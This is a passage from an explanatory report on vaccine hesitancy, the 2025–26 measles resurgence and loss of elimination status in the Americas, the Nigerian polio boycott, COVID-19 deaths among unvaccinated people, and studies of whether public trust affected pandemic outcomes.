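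Accounts of the study disagree about whether women and Black people were more likely to stay unvaccinated. O'Hare and McDonald report that both were, while Joi reports that women were less likely to stay unvaccinated. Sassmannshausen reports that Black participants had been three times as likely as White participants to express hesitancy, but that non-White participants were no less likely than others to get vaccinated later.

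The study does not show what changed people's minds. The researchers credit time and growing information, but they did not test any campaign or message. Some people may have got vaccinated because they wanted to travel, their employer required it or a relative died. The results also come from one country with a free and well-organised rollout, and the firmest opponents of vaccines tend to avoid scientific surveys.

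### Willing people who never get vaccinated

Many people who intend to get vaccinated don't. In August 2025, researchers in New York asked 3,390 American adults about their vaccination plans, and the following March they checked who had been vaccinated. CIDRAP's *People who say they’ll get vaccinated against COVID and flu often don’t* reports that 39 per cent of those willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine had not had one, nor had 16 per cent of those willing to have a flu vaccine. For the COVID-19 vaccine, 24 per cent of people who said they would definitely get it didn't, compared with 66 per cent of those who said they probably would.

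The researchers counted 68 per cent of participants as willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine, so people who were willing but did not get it made up about 27 per cent of the whole sample. At most 32 per cent were unwilling and unvaccinated. Willing people therefore made up at least 45 per cent of the unvaccinated. This may overstate how many unvaccinated people intended to get the vaccine, because the researchers also counted anyone vaccinated the previous season as willing, whatever their current plans.

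American parents' plans for flu vaccination show a similar difference between firm and vague intentions. At the end of December 2024, according to NAIIS (2026), an American immunisation summit, 43.5 per cent of children had received a flu vaccine. The parents of another 6 per cent said they would definitely have their child vaccinated, and the parents of 12.7 per cent said they probably would or were unsure. Final coverage was 49.8 per cent, almost exactly the share already vaccinated plus the share whose parents were definite. These totals don't show which parents followed through, but the less certain group seems to have added very little.

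Practical obstacles explain part of the gap. In the New York study, a third of the willing people who missed a flu vaccine said they had trouble finding a convenient time, place or appointment, compared with 7.5 per cent of the unwilling. People who lacked secure food or housing were twice as likely as others to miss it. Doubts also mattered. Willing people who weren't confident in vaccine safety were about three times as likely to miss the flu vaccine as those who were very confident. Someone with a mild worry may agree to a vaccine in principle but make little effort to get it.

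CIDRAP's *Survey* describes an August 2026 poll of 1,206 American adults by the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases, which concluded that uncertainty and poor access may also be holding down vaccine uptake. Medical societies recommend COVID-19 vaccines for adults, but 49 per cent of respondents thought the vaccine was not recommended for them or didn't know. Most respondents (71 per cent) agreed that the benefits of vaccines strongly outweigh the risks. About one in five had tried to get a vaccine against a respiratory disease and run into a problem, such as a shortage or a long wait.

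In the University of Michigan poll, by contrast, hardly any respondents gave time, cost or eligibility as their reason for not getting vaccinated, according to CIDRAP's *Large share of older US adults haven’t had a recent flu or COVID vaccine*. The three polls are compatible if access problems mainly affect people who already want a vaccine. People who see no need for one don't look for an appointment, so they never find out how hard it is to get. Easier access would then get many willing people vaccinated, but the Michigan results suggest much of the shortfall in COVID-19 vaccination among older Americans would remain.

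### Attitudes since 2020

After the pandemic began, the share of people who considered vaccines important for children fell in 52 of the 55 countries with comparable surveys. UNICEF reported this in 2023, using data from the Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group in London. The share fell by more than a third in South Korea, Japan, Ghana, Senegal and Papua New Guinea, but held steady or rose in China, India and Mexico. In almost half of the countries, more than 80 per cent of people still thought vaccines important. UNICEF warned that such opinions change quickly and that the surveys could not establish a lasting trend.

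The United States has a longer record from the polling company Gallup, which asks Americans how important it is that parents vaccinate their children. The share answering "extremely" or "very" was 94 per cent in 2001, 84 per cent in 2019 and 69 per cent in 2024, according to Walker (2026), in *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*. In October 2026 it was 72 per cent, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The share fell 10 points in the 18 years to 2019 and 15 points in the next five, so the decline began well before COVID-19 but was much faster afterwards. Brenan (2026), in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, finds that attitudes have worsened most among Republicans.

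Few Americans reject vaccines consistently. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, asked 2,480 adults in May about four false claims, such as that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles. Eight per cent thought all four were definitely or probably true, and 1 per cent were sure of most of them. Fifty-five per cent rejected all four, while 31 per cent believed some but not others and were unsure about at least half. *Health concerns and government distrust*, an analysis of hesitant Americans in early 2021, likewise found that the largest group, about 55 per cent, had no dominant reason for their hesitancy. Members of this group had about a 6 per cent chance of saying they disliked vaccines in general.

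In England, if the people with linked records were typical, a little over 1 per cent of all participants were hesitant and never had a COVID-19 vaccine. The real share is probably higher, for the reasons above, but lasting refusers still seem to be far fewer than people with doubts. This pattern applies to first doses during an emergency. Most American adults now turn down updated COVID-19 vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*, though most of them do not oppose vaccines in general.

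Some people also doubt vaccines while supporting them. In 2026, 39 per cent of respondents to Research!America's *In thinking about childhood vaccines, to what extent do you agree with the following?* worried that childhood vaccines cause harm. In the same series, 84 per cent agreed that these vaccines save millions of lives. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

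Gallup thinks doubts about COVID-19 vaccines have spread to childhood ones. Its 2024 report, quoted by TechTarget, traced the widening political divide to the pandemic, when Democrats tended to follow official medical guidance and Republicans were often sceptical of it. KFF's poll offers some evidence of a link. Among parents who had skipped or delayed childhood vaccines, 55 per cent thought it probably or definitely true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 29 per cent of parents who had kept up with the schedule. But parents who already distrusted vaccines in 2019 would have been more likely to believe this, so we can't tell from the poll which doubt came first.

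Distrust of COVID-19 vaccines has spread to other vaccines only partly, if at all. The Association of Immunization Managers' *Trust In Vaccines* reports that more than 80 per cent of American adults are confident that the polio and measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines are safe, compared with 65 per cent for flu vaccines and just under half for COVID-19 vaccines. Opinions of measles and COVID-19 vaccines have even moved in different directions. KFF found that the share of adults certain that measles vaccines are not more dangerous than measles rose from 38 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2026. The share certain that COVID-19 vaccines had not killed more people than the virus fell from 47 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent.

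Parents' doubts are now more often about when and how to vaccinate than about whether to vaccinate. In a September 2026 KFF poll described in CIDRAP's *Poll*, three quarters of parents said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks. Yet 48 per cent believed it is healthier to space vaccines out than to give several in one visit, although there is no strong evidence for this. Spacing leaves a child unprotected for longer and requires more appointments, which even willing parents may miss.

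## What falling vaccination has cost

Measles is often the first disease to return when vaccination falls, because it is so contagious that a drop in coverage of two or three percentage points matters. In a population with no immunity, one case infects about 12 to 18 other people, a number known as R0. If R0 is 15, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/15, or 93.3 per cent.

CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine at 92.4 per cent for the 2025–26 school year. Two doses protect about 97 per cent of the people who receive them. If the whole population had the same coverage and mixed at random, then:

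immune share = 0.924 × 0.97 = 0.896

susceptible share = 1 − 0.896 = 0.104

effective reproduction number = 15 × 0.104 = 1.56

Coverage in 2019–20 was 95.2 per cent, which gives an effective reproduction number of 1.15, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). Coverage has since fallen by less than three percentage points, but the susceptible share of the population has risen by about a third, from 7.7 to 10.4 per cent. In the simplest model, an unchecked outbreak would infect 1.9 per cent of the population at the old coverage and 6.4 per cent at the new one.

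The model overstates the danger. It predicts growing outbreaks even at the usual coverage target of 95 per cent, yet the United States stayed near that level for two decades without sustained spread. Real outbreaks are more limited because young children mix with adults, most of whom are immune, and because health workers isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. The model is more useful for showing how quickly the risk rises as coverage falls than for predicting the size of any real outbreak.

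### Clusters of unvaccinated people

Very different populations can have the same average coverage of 92.4 per cent. The table compares ten schools that each have this coverage with ten schools of the same size where most of the unvaccinated children attend one school.

| Schools | Coverage | Susceptible | Effective reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten alike | 92.4% | 10.4% | 1.56 |
| Nine of the ten | 97% | 5.9% | 0.89 |
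| The tenth | 51% | 50.5% | 7.6 |

In the clustered case, an outbreak would die out in nine of the schools but infect almost every susceptible child in the tenth. Raising average coverage might not prevent this. If nine schools had 98 per cent coverage and the tenth had 70 per cent, the average would meet the 95 per cent target, but each case in the tenth school would still infect almost five others.

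The vaccination status of American measles patients suggests that outbreaks are clustered in communities with low coverage. If measles were spreading evenly through a population with 92.4 per cent coverage, about 27 per cent of cases would be in vaccinated people, because the vaccine fails in 3 per cent of recipients and most people have received it. But 97 per cent of patients in 2026 were unvaccinated or had an unknown status, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). The other 3 per cent were known to be vaccinated, which is the share we would expect in a community where only half the people had received a 97 per cent effective vaccine. The comparison is rough, since some patients of unknown status were probably vaccinated.

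The location of the cases also fits this explanation. The Pan American Health Organization's *Epidemiological Alert* (2026) lists 2,260 US cases by mid-July. South Carolina and Utah had 53 per cent of them but have less than 3 per cent of the country's population. Between mid-July and mid-November, the total rose from 110 to 1,542 in Pennsylvania and from two to 651 in Wisconsin. *U.S. loses measles elimination status* (Webster, 2026) identifies a single county, Lancaster, as the centre of Pennsylvania's outbreak.

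### The loss of measles elimination

A country has eliminated measles when the virus has not spread continuously within it for at least 12 months, although travellers may still bring in cases. It loses that status when a virus of the same genotype and lineage circulates without interruption for 12 months or more. Genetic sequencing helps distinguish one long chain of infections from separate imports. In the United States, 91 per cent of samples of the dominant genotype shared one distinctive sequence. PAHO's commission also considers vaccination coverage, surveillance quality and outbreak response.

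In 2016, the Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate measles. The region lost that status when the virus re-established itself in Venezuela and Brazil, and regained it in 2024. On 10 November 2025, PAHO announced that the region had lost it again after a year of continuous spread in Canada (PAHO, 2026). On 17 November 2026, PAHO withdrew the status of Mexico, Bolivia and the United States, which had held it since 2000 (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026). Six countries in WHO's European region, including Britain and Spain, had lost theirs in January 2026 (Xinhua, *Why is measles making a global comeback?*, 2026).

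The status depends on how long an outbreak lasts, not on how many people it infects. The figures in this table come from PAHO's August alert.

| Country | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2026, to mid-July | Elimination status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 9 | 30,371 | Not withdrawn |
| Mexico | 6,614 | 12,255 | Lost in November 2026 |
| United States | 2,288 | 2,260 | Lost in November 2026 |
| Canada | 5,462 | 1,107 | Lost in November 2025 |
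| Bolivia | 449 | 65 | Lost in November 2026 |

Guatemala had by far the largest outbreak but almost no cases in 2025, so the virus had probably not circulated there for 12 months. Bolivia lost its status with only 65 cases in the first half of the year.

PAHO had confirmed 58,213 measles cases and 82 deaths in the Americas by 13 November 2026, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). All of 2025 had about 15,000 cases and 29 deaths. Of the patients in the first half of 2026, 73 per cent were unvaccinated and another 17 per cent had unknown vaccination status.

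The American measles outbreak has grown quickly since the summer. The country had recorded more than 5,400 cases in 2026 when it lost its elimination status, and by 3 December it had recorded 6,943, the most in any year since 1991. Parkinson (2026) reports in *Measles Update* that 904 of these were added to the count in the nine days to 3 December. By then, hospitals had admitted 775 patients and CDC had confirmed 12 deaths.

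The number of deaths is disputed. In mid-November state health departments had reported ten, while CDC listed six. Contagion Live reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had asked CDC not to count deaths reported by states, citing a lack of evidence that they were associated with measles. Pennsylvania counts anyone with confirmed measles who dies within 30 days of the first symptoms, unless an unrelated event caused the death. That rule could include a few patients who died of something else, and it would miss anyone who died of measles after 30 days.

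These losses are reversible. PAHO's director said in November that Canada had stopped the outbreak that ended its elimination status. To regain that status, a country must remain free of continuous spread for at least 12 months.

### Refusal and missed access

Some of the gap in American vaccination coverage comes from parents refusing vaccines. Education Week (2026) reports that 4.2 per cent of kindergartners, about 155,000 children, had an exemption from at least one required vaccine in 2025–26, up from 3.6 per cent a year earlier. The vast majority of exemptions were for non-medical reasons. *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) finds that medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so parents' religious or personal objections account for the whole rise.

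About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of two MMR doses, according to the American Hospital Association's *CDC reports increase in kindergarten vaccine exemptions*. Even if every exempt child was among them, at least 125,000 had no exemption. Some of these children were probably behind schedule, and others may have had the vaccine but not the paperwork. A school that checks records and offers appointments could reach many of them without changing any parent's mind.

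Exemptions are also an imperfect measure of new refusals. They rose by 0.6 percentage points in the latest year, while MMR coverage fell by only 0.1 points, from 92.5 per cent. One possible explanation is that many of the newly exempt children would have gone unvaccinated even without an exemption.

In the rest of the world, lack of access matters much more. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* puts first-dose coverage at 69 per cent in low-income countries and 93 per cent in high-income ones, and second-dose coverage at 57 and 91 per cent. Children in conflict and crisis settings are far less likely than others to get vaccinated. The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters* (2026) reports that WHO linked the stalled progress to misinformation, but worldwide first-dose coverage has fallen only from 86 per cent before the pandemic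 to 84 per cent, a much smaller difference than the 24-point gap between rich and poor countries.

Measles also kills mostly where access is poor. *Measles is making a comeback in some countries* (Geddes, 2026) reports WHO's estimate that 9.8 million people caught measles in 2025 and about 72,000 died, the fewest in any year since 2000. Africa had a quarter of the infections and 39 per cent of the deaths, while the Americas had less than 1 per cent of either. The countries that have lost their measles elimination status therefore account for very little of the global toll, and deaths worldwide can keep falling while vaccination declines in North America.

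National averages hide similar differences. Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026) notes that nearly half of all infections occurred in WHO's South-East Asia region, which has the highest first-dose coverage of any region, at 96 per cent. According to the WHO report it describes, measles spread more widely in the Americas partly because of mobile groups of vaccine-hesitant people in North America. Yet the people who refuse vaccines are often not the ones who die. Of the 29 people who died in the region in 2025, 22 were Indigenous, and PAHO has warned that the outbreaks disproportionately affect people who face barriers to health care.

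The harm from missed doses can also take decades to appear. People in their twenties made up 31 per cent of cases in the Americas in the first half of 2026, more than any other ten-year age group. Many would have been due their vaccines around the turn of the century, so their infections are weak evidence of parents' attitudes now.

It is too early to measure the effect of recent aid cuts. The Measles & Rubella Partnership warned in *Measles Cases Surge as Immunization Coverage Stalls and Funding Falls* that progress was under threat, but worldwide vaccination coverage hardly changed in 2025. The global average could hide sharp losses in a few countries that depend on donors, and children who miss their vaccines may not be exposed to the virus for years.

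### The polio boycott in northern Nigeria

A disease can spread across borders when people in one region refuse a vaccine and people in others have poor access to it. In 2003 political and religious leaders in the northern Nigerian states of Kano, Kaduna and Zamfara told parents not to let their children have the oral polio vaccine. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) describes rumours that the vaccine contained HIV or drugs to make Muslim girls infertile.

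Many families already had a reason for distrust. In 1996 Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven of the 200 children in the trial died, and families said nobody had told them it was an experiment. Some people also wondered why foreign donors paid for repeated house-to-house polio campaigns when clinics lacked basic medicines.

Kano held out longest, for almost a year. It resumed vaccination in July 2004, after talks with religious leaders, new tests of the vaccine and an agreement to use doses made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Nigeria's recorded polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 782 in 2004. These counts include only children paralysed by the virus. Roughly one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 782 cases imply more than 150,000 infections. Cases kept rising after the boycott ended and passed 1,100 in 2006.

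Investigators used genetic sequencing to trace the virus abroad. CDC's *Resurgence of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Transmission and Consequences of Importation* (2006) reported that 21 previously polio-free countries became infected between 2002 and 2005, mostly with virus that originated in Nigeria. In 2005, Yemen had nearly 480 cases, and Indonesia, which had been free of wild polio for ten years, had about 300.

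The boycott does not account for all of this. Vaccination in northern Nigeria was already poor before 2003, and some of the virus had spread abroad by then. The boycott kept a source of infection going, but the virus could cause large outbreaks in other countries only where many children were unprotected. That was usually because routine services were weak or mass campaigns had stopped, not because parents had joined a boycott. Places with high coverage mostly saw few cases or none.

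### COVID-19 deaths among unvaccinated Americans

Measles and polio vaccines protect most children for many years, so a decline in coverage can take time to cause deaths. During COVID-19, the cost of going unvaccinated appeared within months. Researchers usually estimate it by asking how many unvaccinated people would have survived if they had died at the same rate as vaccinated people of similar age:

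preventable deaths = deaths among unvaccinated people × share of deaths that the vaccine prevents

If a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of deaths, for example, 9 of every 10 deaths among unvaccinated people were preventable.

*Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023) estimates that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths between the end of May 2021 and early September 2022. KFF had earlier estimated 234,000 for June 2021 to March 2022, or about 60 per cent of adult COVID-19 deaths in those months. The two totals are almost the same although the first covers five more months, so their assumptions differ. Researchers at Brown University and Microsoft estimated 319,000, but they counted from January 2021, when most American adults could not yet get a dose, so some of those deaths were due to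 limited supply.

These estimates start from recorded deaths, so they avoid much of the uncertainty in the worldwide estimates of lives saved, which depend on simulated epidemics or assumed fatality rates. But people who get vaccinated tend to be more careful and in better health, which makes the vaccine look more effective than it is. The calculation also ignores infections that vaccinated people would not have passed on, which lowers the estimates. Vaccines were free and plentiful by the summer of 2021, but some people were still unvaccinated because they could not take time off work or leave home, not because they refused.

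Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated, so if the vaccines saved many lives, the two groups' death rates should have diverged once everyone could get a dose. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) examined this using data on 538,159 people who died between 2018 and 2021 at age 25 or over. The researchers linked each death to the person's party registration in 2017, before the pandemic could have affected their choice of party. They then estimated how far deaths among each party's voters exceeded the number expected from pre-pandemic patterns, allowing for age, county and season.

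Before May 2021, when all adults became eligible for vaccines, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. The Republican rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. From May to the end of the year, the Republican rate was 7.7 points higher (95 per cent range 6.0 to 9.3), or 43 per cent higher in relative terms. This implies that deaths were roughly 26 per cent above normal among Republicans and 18 per cent among Democrats.

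The timing rules out many other explanations. Republicans and Democrats differ in income, education and health, but comparing each group with its own past removes any constant effect of those differences. The study also compared voters within counties, so where they lived explains little of the gap. The gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates, as expected if differences in vaccination caused it.

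Even so, the researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated. Republicans may also have returned to crowded indoor events sooner in 2021 or been less willing to wear masks during the Delta wave, and either could also have widened the gap. If Republicans had caught the virus more often in 2020, their immunity would have narrowed it. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and two states cannot represent the country. The study is good evidence that something that changed in the spring of 2021 led to more deaths among Republicans, and lower vaccination is the most likely cause, but it does not establish how many deaths were due to refusing the vaccine.

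### What carries over to a new pathogen

Clusters of low coverage would probably also matter for a less contagious disease. If a disease had an R0 of 3 and a vaccine as effective as the one for measles, uniform coverage of 92.4 per cent would reduce the effective reproduction number to 0.31. But in a community with 51 per cent coverage the number would be 1.5, so an outbreak could grow there even though the country as a whole was far above the herd immunity threshold.

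Refusal of the measles vaccine is a poor guide to how many people would refuse a vaccine in a new pandemic. The measles vaccine has six decades of safety data, and most parents today have never seen the disease. In a pandemic, people would see the disease around them, but the vaccine would be new, and newness was the most common source of hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines in England.

When measles coverage slips, nine in ten people are still immune, and health workers have a vaccine ready when a case appears. Almost nobody would be immune to a new pathogen, so for the first months the supply of doses would limit protection more than vaccine refusal would.

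The harm from vaccine refusal depends partly on whether the vaccine blocks infection. The measles vaccine does, so a small fall in coverage can take a community below the herd immunity threshold and cause an outbreak that also reaches infants too young to be vaccinated. A vaccine that mainly prevents deaths, like the COVID-19 vaccines once Omicron had spread, has no such threshold. Deaths rise roughly in proportion to the number of people who go without it, and most of those deaths are among the unvaccinated.

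## Whether public trust changes the outcome of a pandemic

Two kinds of trust might limit a pandemic. Institutional trust, which is confidence in governments and health bodies, may make people more willing to follow advice, report an illness and accept a new vaccine. Interpersonal trust, which is people's confidence in one another, may lead them to take more precautions because they expect others to do the same. Trust could also do harm, because people who trust their neighbours may mix with them more freely, and people who trust a government will follow its bad advice as well as its good advice.

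The link between trust and vaccination has the most direct support. Larson (2024), in *Building public trust in preparation for future health shocks*, describes a Swiss study in which researchers questioned 601 people in two waves during the 2009 influenza vaccination campaign. Trust in medical organisations predicted who had been vaccinated six months later. Because the researchers measured trust first, a good experience of vaccination can't explain the result.

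CIDRAP's *Greater trust in the FDA, CDC tied to higher flu vaccine uptake* reports a similar pattern among 1,166 American adults in the 2024–25 season. A one-point rise on a trust score was associated with a 42 per cent increase in the likelihood of flu vaccination. Vaccination was linked to trust in the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and local health departments, but not clearly to trust in the president. The survey counted people who only planned to get the vaccine as vaccinated, though many such people never get it.

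Trusting people may be more cautious for other reasons, such as age or education. Surveys of individuals also can't show whether countries with more public trust have milder epidemics. Researchers have to compare countries to find that out.

### The 177-country study

The best-known comparison is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), which covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to the end of September 2021. Its infection estimates come from a model that combined deaths, hospital admissions, reported cases and antibody surveys, and corrected for unrecorded deaths.

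The researchers first adjusted for background differences between countries, most of which governments could do little about. For infections, these included the season, national income, population density and the share of people living at low altitude. For the infection fatality rate, they included age, obesity and smoking. The researchers then tested 28 other characteristics one at a time to see which were associated with fewer infections or a lower fatality rate.

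Neither pandemic preparedness scores nor measures of health-care capacity predicted countries' infection or fatality rates. Countries with more interpersonal trust, more trust in government and less government corruption tended to have fewer infections. On its own, interpersonal trust accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in government for 7.4 per cent. Neither kind of trust was clearly associated with the fatality rate.

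Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many fewer infections there would have been if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which they place at about the 75th percentile. If trust caused the differences in infections between countries, the world would have had 12.9 per cent fewer infections with Danish trust in government (95 per cent range 5.7 to 17.8) and 40.3 per cent fewer with Danish interpersonal trust (24.3 to 51.4). The study's infection and fatality rates imply about 11 million deaths over the period. If deaths fell in proportion to infections, the two reductions would have saved about 1.5 million and 4.6 million lives. These figures can't be added, because countries with one kind of trust often have the other.

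The researchers also looked for behaviour that might explain the link between trust and infections. In upper-middle-income and high-income countries, where people could get vaccines, higher trust was associated with higher vaccine coverage. But trust was already associated with fewer infections by mid-October 2020, before any country had a large vaccination campaign, so vaccination can't explain the early association. Smartphone data don't explain it either, because they showed larger reductions in movement in less corrupt countries, but the study reports no such association for trust. Trusting people may have worn masks more or stayed at home when ill, but the study did not establish this.

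### Objections to the link with trust

Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design their study to identify causes. One problem is that a pandemic can change trust. Some of their trust surveys date from as late as 2021, after people had seen how well their governments coped. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, reports that trust rose in some countries early in the pandemic, including Finland and New Zealand, and fell in others, including Britain and Brazil. Casey also cites a study in which more deaths were associated with less trust in government policy.

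In Casey's own analysis of 35 mostly rich countries, trust measured before the pandemic was still associated with fewer deaths. Countries where the share of people who trusted the government was 10 percentage points higher had about 230 fewer reported deaths per million by September 2021, and those where interpersonal trust was 10 points higher had about 150 fewer. Leaving out China, which has very high trust and reported very few deaths, hardly changed these results. But other measures of trust showed no effect, and Casey dropped variables that did not help the model. With so many candidate variables and only 35 countries, some would probably fit by chance.

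The model also predicted far too many deaths for Australia, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. All of them are islands except South Korea, whose only land border is with North Korea. They could therefore close their borders effectively, which would have been harder for Belgium at any level of public trust.

Differences in wealth and culture are harder to remove. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for income, but they tested trust separately from inequality and corruption, both of which tend to be high where interpersonal trust is low. We therefore can't tell from their results whether trust itself matters or is mainly a sign of a fair and well-run society. A campaign that raised trust without changing anything else might fall well short of the 40 per cent figure.

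Comparisons within one country avoid some of these differences. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found fewer COVID-19 deaths in counties with more interpersonal trust, after adjusting for income, age, health insurance and voting. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that states with more institutional trust had higher vaccination rates and lower excess mortality in the first year, but that their excess mortality then rose more in the second and third years. This might be because more frail people had survived the first year in those states, but it is hard to tell with only 16 states.

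Some studies link trust to worse outcomes. Casey describes an analysis of 107 countries in which trust in government and in science was associated with fewer deaths, but interpersonal trust was associated with more. The researchers suggested that people saw less need for precautions around others they trusted. In another study, infections peaked sooner in countries with very low or very high trust than in countries with moderate trust.

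Sweden is the usual example of a high-trust country that did badly, though how badly depends on the period measured. In 2020 it had far more deaths per head than Norway or Finland, where people trust each other and their governments about as much. Sweden relied more on voluntary precautions in the first wave, so the difference may reflect what the authorities asked people to do rather than whether people complied. Over the whole pandemic, Sweden's excess mortality was low by European standards.

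Later studies often repeat the original weaknesses. *Does Government Trust Matter?* again finds fewer deaths where people trust the government more. But the same regression links mask mandates and public information campaigns to more deaths, probably because governments introduced them when deaths were rising. Since the regression can't separate cause from effect for these measures, it is unlikely to do so for trust.

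### The dispute over preparedness scores

Preparedness scores did not predict pandemic outcomes. The Global Health Security Index, one of the main scores, rates countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In 2019 it ranked the United States first.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries, which tend to have older populations and record more of their deaths. For each of 183 countries, they calculated:

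mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group died at the American rate

A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many deaths as its age structure would predict at American death rates. The table shows how much this adjustment for age matters. A positive correlation means that better-prepared countries had more deaths. The first two rows come from Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*.

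| Countries and measure | Correlation with preparedness score |
|---|---|
| Major EU countries and Britain, reported deaths early in the pandemic | +0.52 |
| Same countries, reported deaths by July 2021 | −0.55 |
| 183 countries, excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, not adjusted for age | +0.11 |
| 183 countries, excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

But Bollyky and colleagues had also adjusted for age and unrecorded deaths, and still found no association. Ledesma and colleagues' result disappeared when they used excess deaths estimated by WHO or *The Economist*. They think those estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but for many poor countries all estimates of excess deaths come largely from models, so we can't tell from the data. Isaac also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

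The index itself includes some measures of trust. In Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, public confidence in government had a correlation of −0.37 with the mortality ratio, and government effectiveness −0.60. Disease surveillance in real time and the number of trained epidemiologists had correlations of only about −0.1. So even the study that defends preparedness scores finds that much of their predictive power comes from the quality of government and public confidence in it, not from technical capacity. (Bollyky and colleagues found no association with government effectiveness, so the two studies still disagree about part of this.)

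### A sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

The best evidence that distrust itself causes harm comes from scandals, because a sudden revelation changes trust while a country's wealth and culture stay the same. In March 2011, a Pakistani doctor working for the CIA began giving hepatitis B vaccines in a poor part of Abbottabad. The CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the city and hoped to get DNA from the children there. The health workers he hired did not know this. In July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden, *The Guardian* revealed the scheme.

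The Pakistani Taliban used the news to accuse health workers of spying and claimed that polio campaigns were a plot to sterilise Muslims. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (*In Vaccines We Trust?*, 2022) measured the effect by comparing children born before and after the disclosure in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. They expected parents in strongly Islamist districts to hear more of the propaganda and find it more credible. A nationwide cause should have reduced vaccination about equally in every district.

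Vaccination instead held steady where Islamist parties had little support and dropped where they had a lot. In districts at the 90th percentile of support, rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent relative to districts at the 10th percentile. If 60 per cent of children would otherwise have been vaccinated, a fall of that size would leave 37 to 46 per cent.

Administrative records show that vaccination drives were no less intense in the more dangerous districts, which suggests that health workers had not stayed away. Vaccination fell more among girls than boys, as we would expect if some parents believed the rumour about sterilisation. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found that parents became less likely to consult a qualified doctor when their children fell ill. In a pandemic, that could delay the detection of cases as well as reduce vaccination.

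Polio cases rose too. A district one standard deviation higher in Islamist support had 0.8 more cases, about double the average. The study is strong evidence that damaged trust can reduce vaccination, but the CIA's deception and the Taliban's propaganda together caused the damage. The fall in vaccination was largest where many people distrusted or ignored the mainstream media, which suggests that the same disclosure would have done less harm without a group ready to exploit it. In 2013 the heads of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

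### The Tuskegee study and the Dengvaxia affair

The effects of the Tuskegee syphilis study are less certain. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld effective treatment to see how the disease progressed. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker compared the change among older Black men with the change among other groups after the study became public in 1972, and checked whether the gap was wider closer to Tuskegee.

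After the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, older Black men near Tuskegee became more mistrustful of medicine, saw doctors less and died sooner. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35 per cent of the life expectancy gap with White men in 1980.

Economists dispute this estimate. Distance from Tuskegee is a rough measure of how much the news affected someone, because newspapers and television carried it nationwide. Places close to Tuskegee are also in the Deep South, where other changes in the 1970s could have affected older Black men differently. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* warns that blaming the study without clear proof could add to mistrust.

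Mistrust also doesn't always lead to refusal. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a questionnaire on people's willingness to take part in medical research and their fear of becoming "guinea pigs". Black respondents were more fearful than White respondents but about equally willing to take part.

The scandal in the Philippines was over Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine made by Sanofi, which the government began giving to schoolchildren in 2016. More than 800,000 children had received it by November 2017, when Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had never had the disease before vaccination. The government stopped the programme, and many parents blamed the vaccine for children's deaths, mostly without proof.

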